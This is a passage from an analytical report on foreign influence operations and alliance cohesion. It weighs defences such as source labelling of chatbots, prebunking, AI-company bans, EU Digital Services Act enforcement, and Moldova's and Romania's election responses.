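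Influence on elites is the strongest part of the objection because it doesn't depend on how many people an operation reaches. The Stasi's secret work on the Brandt vote in 1972 needed no public audience, and the operation that Anthropic linked to the United Arab Emirates profiled members of the European Parliament. The Israeli experiment suggests that false reports of what voters want could also influence politicians. But the evidence on recent operations covers only what operators prepared or attempted. To show that an operation succeeded, researchers would need to know what a politician believed before and after it, and few politicians would give them that information.

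### What holds an alliance together

NATO has survived the fall in trust so far. At their July 2026 summit in Ankara, its leaders restated the promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all, which Secretary General Mark Rutte called "ironclad" (NATO, 2026). The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) judged in *The Ankara Summit* (2026) that tensions had eased, but expected the United States to do less in future. A summit declaration is easy to sign, so governments' reasons for signing it are more informative than its wording.

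The most obvious reason is Russia. Several European intelligence agencies think it may look to attack a NATO state by 2030, according to the Centre for European Reform's *Rearming Europe for deterrence* (2026). In every European country Pew surveyed, at least six in ten people had an unfavourable view of Russia. Losing faith in Washington has not made Europeans turn to Moscow. Even with the Iran war driving up energy prices, strong support for returning to Russian oil and gas was confined to Bulgaria, Hungary, Italy and some radical-right voters elsewhere. Instead, more people in most countries came to favour higher defence spending, as Crawford's account of threats would predict. But some governments see the danger as less urgent than others do. *Beyond Defense Spending* (Smith, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2026) lists differences over threats among the alliance's deeper fractures.

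Institutions help alliances last because members stay in them unless they decide to leave. The North Atlantic Treaty requires a member to give a year's notice before leaving. An American law of December 2023 also bars a president from leaving the treaty without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. These rules give opponents of withdrawal time to organise, as American diplomats did during the notice period in the Philippines. But a president can still withdraw troops or cast doubt on the promise to defend allies, which could weaken the alliance just as much.

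Armed forces that work together every day are harder to separate. NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes multinational air patrols over the alliance's eastern members and a new air operations centre in Norway. A command based in Norfolk, Virginia, took on responsibility for Denmark, Finland and Sweden. Hungary contributed to the air patrols even while its government was obstructing EU support for Ukraine. But integration also creates dependence, because European forces still lack capabilities that only the United States provides.

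Agreement between political parties may matter most, because it decides whether voters get a real choice about the alliance. NATO also looks weakest in this respect. Three quarters of American Democrats view NATO favourably, compared with 42 percent of Republicans, so a change of president can now change American policy far more than a one-point shift in public opinion.

Half of Americans say relations with Europe have suffered but will probably improve under a new administration, and majorities in nine European countries also expect an improvement. For now, that expectation gives allied governments a reason to wait rather than leave. Between 17 and 36 percent of people in the European countries surveyed think the harm could outlast Trump. ECFR's *Making defence European again* (2026) proposes that Europeans prepare for this by using NATO's existing command structure, EU money and smaller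 groups of willing states to defend themselves with less American help, or none.

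## How well defences work

Defences against covert operations cannot undo the damage that allied leaders do to each other in public, but they might stop an operator from making it worse. Psychologists have tested some of these defences in randomised trials, but the evidence for others, such as exposing an operation before an election, comes from a few cases with no comparison group. Operations that exploit a true grievance are hard to counter with any of these defences, as they are with fact-checking.

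### Naming the source

Labelling a message with its source is meant to make people more sceptical of the message. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested whether this works for chatbots. In April 2026, 403 American adults gave their opinion on either government surveillance or the claim that social media makes people stupid. They then read that they would be talking to "DiscoveryAI", a new American model, or "ZhengheAI", a new Chinese one, and exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued against their view. The chatbot was GPT-4o in both groups, so only the label differed.

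On average, participants moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position, and the label made no detectable difference. Before the conversation, they trusted the Chinese model's intentions less but thought it just as competent. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin. The researchers excluded anyone who could not recall the model's name and country, so inattention does not explain the result.

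The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 0.28 standard deviations (roughly 5 points on their scale, or half the average movement), but not a smaller one. Neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones. People might be warier of a Chinese chatbot that argued for closing American bases in Okinawa, since China would gain from that. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot became less persuasive when people thought it had a partisan bias. A label that explains a speaker's motive may therefore work better than one that gives only a nationality.

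Disclosure rules will probably do little to reduce persuasion. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are talking to a machine. But in an experiment with about 1,600 Americans, published in 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling policy messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. In the RT experiment described earlier, viewers were likewise persuaded even when they knew that Moscow paid for the channel. Disclosure still has value because people are entitled to know who is addressing them, and journalists can follow up a name. But covert operators will ignore the rule. Disclosure also does not answer a true complaint, since residents troubled by aircraft noise still have that problem after they learn that a post about it came from Beijing.

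### Warning people in advance

Prebunking, also called inoculation, warns people about manipulation before they encounter it. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes warnings about specific false claims from warnings about techniques, such as cherry-picking. Only warnings about techniques are much use against a true grievance. Every event in the *People's Daily* report on the Okinawan protest took place, but a warning about cherry-picking could help readers notice what the report left out.

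Teaching people to recognise manipulation has a real but small effect. In the best-known field test, published in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about techniques such as emotional language and false dilemmas, and viewers became slightly better at recognising them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated that if every user on a simulated Twitter saw such videos, each would share only 1.6 fewer posts over a month. Even that estimate assumes that the effect lasts the whole month, carries over from YouTube to Twitter, and reduces sharing as much as it reduces susceptibility. The model also applied the effect only to untrustworthy sources, so it does not cover accurate news stories that an operator amplifies.

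How fast the protection fades depends on the format. In five experiments with more than 11,000 participants, published in 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that written and video warnings could still work after a month, while the effect of games faded sooner. Reminders helped people retain what they had learned. The results of media literacy lessons also vary. A 2020 study by Andrew Guess and colleagues found that Facebook's tips for spotting false news helped Americans tell false headlines from mainstream ones, and some of the benefit remained several weeks later. The tips also helped educated Indians, but not for long, and had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India. A months-long classroom course for more than 13,000 pupils in the Indian state of Bihar did better, with gains still visible four months after it ended, but such courses take far more time and money than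 an advertisement.

Warnings can also make people doubt accurate news. Suppose readers rate the believability of true stories at 70 out of 100 and false ones at 50. A warning that lowers both ratings by 10 points makes readers more suspicious but no better at telling the difference. Emma Hoes and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, in experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation all reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones.

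Better lessons may avoid this problem. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) measured the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims, so a general loss of trust would not count as success. Among the roughly 750 Americans who completed the experiment in July 2026, a briefing on common manipulation strategies improved judgement without increasing cynicism. The longer briefings also gave people more time to think, which may explain some of the benefit. The study ran for only two days, so it could not show whether the improvement lasted.

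Correcting people one at a time does not seem to teach them a lasting skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot weakened false beliefs but left people no better at judging new claims later.

Another weakness of these tests for wedge issues is that they count belief in a true claim as a success, even if an operator chose that claim to mislead. Someone who accepted every fact in the *People's Daily* article and concluded that Okinawans wanted to end the alliance could still get a perfect score. A more suitable trial would measure whether readers notice missing context and whether they still take the underlying complaint seriously.

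### What bans achieve

An AI company that bans an operator takes away a cheap, replaceable resource. In the earlier cost example, a usable post cost $0.85 with a commercial model and human review. If a banned operator moves to a free open-weight model and only 50 percent of its drafts are usable, instead of 60 percent, the cost rises to $1.00, which is still about a sixth of what a human writer costs. The campaign against Takaichi likewise went ahead without OpenAI's help.

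The investigation that leads to a ban may be more useful than the ban. In the Takaichi case, the investigation led OpenAI to the campaign's public posts, and tips from such work can help other companies remove accounts they had missed. Investigators lose this source of information if careful operators stop using commercial models. A company may therefore learn more by watching an account before closing it, although it would be helping the operator in the meantime.

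Removal by a social media platform sets an operator back more, because it destroys an audience that takes time to rebuild. Early removal matters most, because it stops an account before it gains a large following. But removing some networks doesn't prevent others from succeeding. TikTok said it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). That year, a little-known candidate with a large TikTok following won the first round of Romania's presidential election.

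When a grievance is true, a platform has good reason to judge an account by its conduct rather than its opinions. It can close an account that falsely claims to belong to an Albertan farmer without ruling on whether Alberta pays too much tax. Real farmers can keep making the same argument under their own names. This approach does nothing about paid influencers who use their real names and don't disclose the payment.

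### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. The act does not ban propaganda. However, eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* notes that the first annual review of these risks listed foreign information manipulation among the dangers to elections and public debate.

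Enforcement on influence operations has been slow.

| Case | Subject | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, opened April 2024 | Deceptive advertising and disinformation, among other matters | Preliminary findings on scam advertisements |
| TikTok, opened December 2024 | Risks to elections, after the Romanian vote | No published result |
| X, decided December 2025 | Misleading blue checkmarks, poor advertising records and barriers to researchers | Fine of €120 million; compliance plan approved in July 2026 |

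The Romanian case deals most directly with covert influence. DailyBusiness.ro reports that the Commission was still collecting evidence from TikTok in October 2026, almost two years after the vote, and Veridica's *Breaking Fake News* says the result is still awaited. The investigation of Meta began with broad concerns about deceptive advertising and disinformation, according to Tech Policy Press, but the findings in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concern financial scams. Some of the remedies the Commission suggests, such as verifying who pays for an advertisement, would also hinder political operators.

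The fine on X is also an indirect defence. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) explains that the paid checkmark made impersonation easier and that poor advertising records kept outsiders from examining possible threats. Better access for researchers could make covert networks easier to find, whether or not their claims are true. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, but this does not yet show that access has improved.

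The delay has several causes. A Commission spokesman said that officials first had to analyse classified documents from Romania. DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) points to the complexity of the law and to geopolitics, since most of the largest platforms are American. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) also reported in November that the Commission's enforcement team was understaffed. National regulators also have gaps in their powers. EU DisinfoLab reported in December that a quarter of the false stories fact-checkers debunked during Spain's election on 29 November 2026 alleged electoral fraud, but that the Spanish regulator lacked the power to press platforms to act. Poland's request that the Commission examine TikTok over the EU-exit videos relied on the same slow procedure.

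These cases last years, too long to be settled within the weeks of an election campaign. The act may gradually make platforms more careful, but so far it has not given a government a quick way to deal with an operation during a campaign.

### Exposure in Moldova and Romania

Governments can act faster by telling the public what they know. Moldova did this before an election and Romania did it after one, with very different outcomes.

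Moldova, a former Soviet republic, is a candidate for EU membership but does not belong to NATO. In October 2024 its voters approved the goal of joining the EU by less than one percentage point, after police said that a network run by the fugitive businessman Ilan Șor had paid more than 100,000 people to influence the vote. Officials warned of further Russian interference during much of the campaign for the September 2025 parliamentary election. Six days before the vote, police carried out about 250 searches and detained 74 people over an alleged plan for riots. A BBC reporter went undercover in a network that paid Moldovans to post propaganda, and linked it to accounts with more than 23 million TikTok views. The pro-European governing party won just over 50 percent of the vote and kept its majority.

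In Romania, Călin Georgescu, a nationalist critic of NATO, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 percent of the vote. On 4 December the president released intelligence summaries describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for him that used thousands of accounts and undeclared payments to influencers. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, although some Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round.

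The published summaries compared the campaign to Russian methods but did not prove who had ordered it. Later that month the investigative site Snoop reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for an influencer campaign that helped Georgescu, though the party said it had never intended to help him. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises European states, warned that a court should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone. Romanian prosecutors presented a fuller case for Russian involvement in September 2025, nine months after the court ruled.

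| | Moldova, 2025 | Romania, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Warnings throughout the campaign | Disclosure after the first round |
| Public evidence | Searches, arrests, payments and undercover reporting | Intelligence summaries, with weak public attribution |
| Action | The vote went ahead, without two excluded parties | The court annulled more than 9 million votes |
| Result | The governing party kept its majority | A pro-European candidate won the rerun in May 2025 |

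Moldova's approach looks better, partly because officials could point to conduct that is illegal whatever opinion it serves. Buying votes is a crime even if the voters' complaints about energy prices are justified. Voters also heard the evidence in time to weigh it. But the result does not show that exposure worked, since the governing party also had support from Moldovans abroad and many voters feared Russia because of the war in neighbouring Ukraine. Moldova's record was also flawed, because the authorities excluded two pro-Russian parties over their alleged financing in the last days before the vote, which left those parties' supporters little time to find an alternative.

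The discontent behind Georgescu's vote persisted after Romania annulled the election. About 2.1 million people had voted for him, many of them angry about prices, corruption and the established parties. The authorities barred him from the rerun, and another nationalist, George Simion, won its first round with 41 percent before losing the runoff to Nicușor Dan. Defenders of the court can argue that undeclared campaign money had made the contest unfair, and that waiting for better evidence might have meant swearing in a president whom nobody could remove.

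The annulment also became a lasting wedge issue between allies, regardless of who was behind the TikTok campaign that prompted it. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked the decision in a speech in Munich as a sign that European governments feared their own voters. In September 2026 the European Parliament approved a report that used the Romanian case to argue for stronger defences. It passed by 420 votes to 220, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”* (2026).

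### When exposure helps the operator

A denial can reach far more people than the claim it denies. Suppose 10,000 people have seen a forged letter. A minister denounces it on television, a million people hear about it, and 98 percent of them accept that it is fake. The 20,000 who don't are twice the forgery's original audience. Silence would have been better, unless the forgery was about to spread anyway. The Breakout Scale can help officials decide whether to respond, since an operation in Category 1 rarely needs a minister's attention. Officials can still privately warn a platform or the person named in a forgery.

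News of interference can also damage trust in elections. In a survey experiment published in 2020, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans to imagine foreign interference in a presidential election. Even modest interference divided respondents by party, as they were more likely to condemn it and lose faith in democracy when it favoured their opponents. A government that exposes an operation against itself therefore faces a public already split over whether to believe it.

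Officials may also label honest dissent as foreign, and the people accused may have no way to prove their independence. A careful announcement would include the accounts or payments involved, the investigators' level of confidence, and a clear statement that most people who hold the opinion have no connection to the campaign. OpenAI did part of this in its report on the data-centre campaign, while Poland's statement on the EU-exit videos fell well short.

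### Dealing with the grievance

If an operator depends on a real grievance, a government could remove the grievance. It might compensate people who bear the burden of a military base, consult them before deciding, or hold an open debate that they can win. Unlike the other defences, this would be worth doing even if no foreign state were involved.

Money helps most when people notice an improvement in their lives. Riccardo Crescenzi and colleagues found in a 2020 paper that EU regional funds reduced the Leave vote in Britain's 2016 referendum only where the local job market had visibly improved. In February 2025 the EU offered Moldova €250 million for an energy crisis, including help with household bills. This may have weakened one of the pro-Russian parties' best arguments before the September election, but nobody can isolate its effect because it came alongside arrests, warnings and much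 else.

Debate can soften views, at least among people who agree to take part. In 2019 researchers at Stanford University gathered more than 500 American voters for a weekend of moderated discussion. Compared with a control group that stayed at home, Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on several of the most divisive issues, including immigration. Alberta's referendum, a much larger open debate, gave separatists a fair hearing and produced a clear answer, though a quarter of voters still wanted to start the process of leaving Canada.

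Consultation that changes nothing may make matters worse. In a 2019 referendum in Okinawa, 72 percent of voters opposed the landfill work for the new base at Henoko. Tokyo continued the work, so opponents could also complain that their own government had ignored the vote.

Critics object that concessions reward agitation, and Poland's dispute over Ukrainian grain supports their objection. After farmers protested against cheap imports from Ukraine in 2023, the EU offered compensation and Poland banned the imports, but protests and border blockades continued into 2024. The ban also harmed Ukraine and strained its relations with Poland, one of its closest supporters, so the concession did some of the damage that Moscow would have wanted. However, the farmers had suffered real losses, and the protests might have been larger without any help.

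Governments can reduce this risk by paying for measured harm instead of for protest. In 2017 a Japanese court awarded about 30 billion yen to some 22,000 people who lived near Kadena, a US air base on Okinawa, because of aircraft noise. A foreign campaign does not strengthen a claim based on noise levels. But the court did not stop the flights, and money cannot settle a dispute with people who want the base removed. No experiment has tested whether fixing a grievance makes a later influence operation less effective. The case for fixing grievances is that it is fair and that an operation with fewer grievances to exploit will plausibly do less harm.

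### Institutions built and closed

The EU has been adding institutions while the United States closes them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the European Democracy Shield, a plan to protect elections, media and public debate, with measures due by 2027 (Bentzen, 2026). CADE Project's *European Commission launches European Democracy Shield and Civil Society Strategy* lists measures including a network of independent fact-checkers, guidance on AI in elections and an updated protocol for using the DSA in a crisis.

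The plan's main new body, the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, started work in February 2026. All 27 member states take part. According to the European Commission's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience*, the centre shares warnings and trains officials, and national contacts met almost every month in 2026. In November it invited researchers, journalists and civil society groups to apply to join an advisory platform. The Brussels Times' *Fight for democratic resilience* warned at the launch that the centre could become a talking shop. Its record so far consists of meetings and training, and nobody has published evidence that it has made an operation less effective.

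The US State Department's Global Engagement Center lost its legal mandate in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its smaller successor in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the cybersecurity agency CISA put its election disinformation staff on leave. That August, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was dismantling the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

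The free-speech argument for these closures is that offices set up to watch foreigners end up judging what citizens say. Foreign operators repeat what citizens already say, so an official who flags a foreign theme may also flag lawful domestic opinion. A platform that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a polite warning as an order. Rubio accused his department's office of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans. Conservative outlets had sued over the office's support for companies that rated news sites, arguing that low ratings lost them advertising. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a related case about government pressure on platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide where persuasion becomes coercion.

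The security case for keeping the offices open rests on information that only a state can gather. Unlike an AI company or an outside researcher, an intelligence agency may be able to trace orders and payments. Days before the 2024 US presidential election, a video showed a supposed Haitian immigrant claiming to have voted several times in Georgia. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publicly attributed it to Russian operators within about a day. Outside researchers might have reached the same conclusion, but voters and election officials would have had less reason to accept it so quickly. Closing the offices also makes it harder to warn allies about operations aimed at them.

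The American government has also restricted speech. Masnick (2026), in *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US*, describes a State Department policy of refusing visas to foreigners who worked on disinformation research, fact-checking or content moderation. A federal court ruled against the policy in 2026. Masnick argues that private researchers cannot be censors because only a government, or someone acting on its behalf, can censor protected speech. This argument is stronger for independent academics than for groups that the government funded.

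Each side identifies a real danger, and a well-designed office can reduce both. France's VIGINUM works from public data, looks for foreign involvement and inauthentic behaviour, and has an ethics committee that reviews its work. An OECD report has suggested that the Netherlands draw on French, Lithuanian and Swedish models for its own unit. An office that publishes its evidence and has no power to order removals gives citizens a way to challenge its mistakes. It would still have to decide whether to announce that a foreign state is spreading a true story, and the announcement could discredit citizens who had been telling the same story for years.
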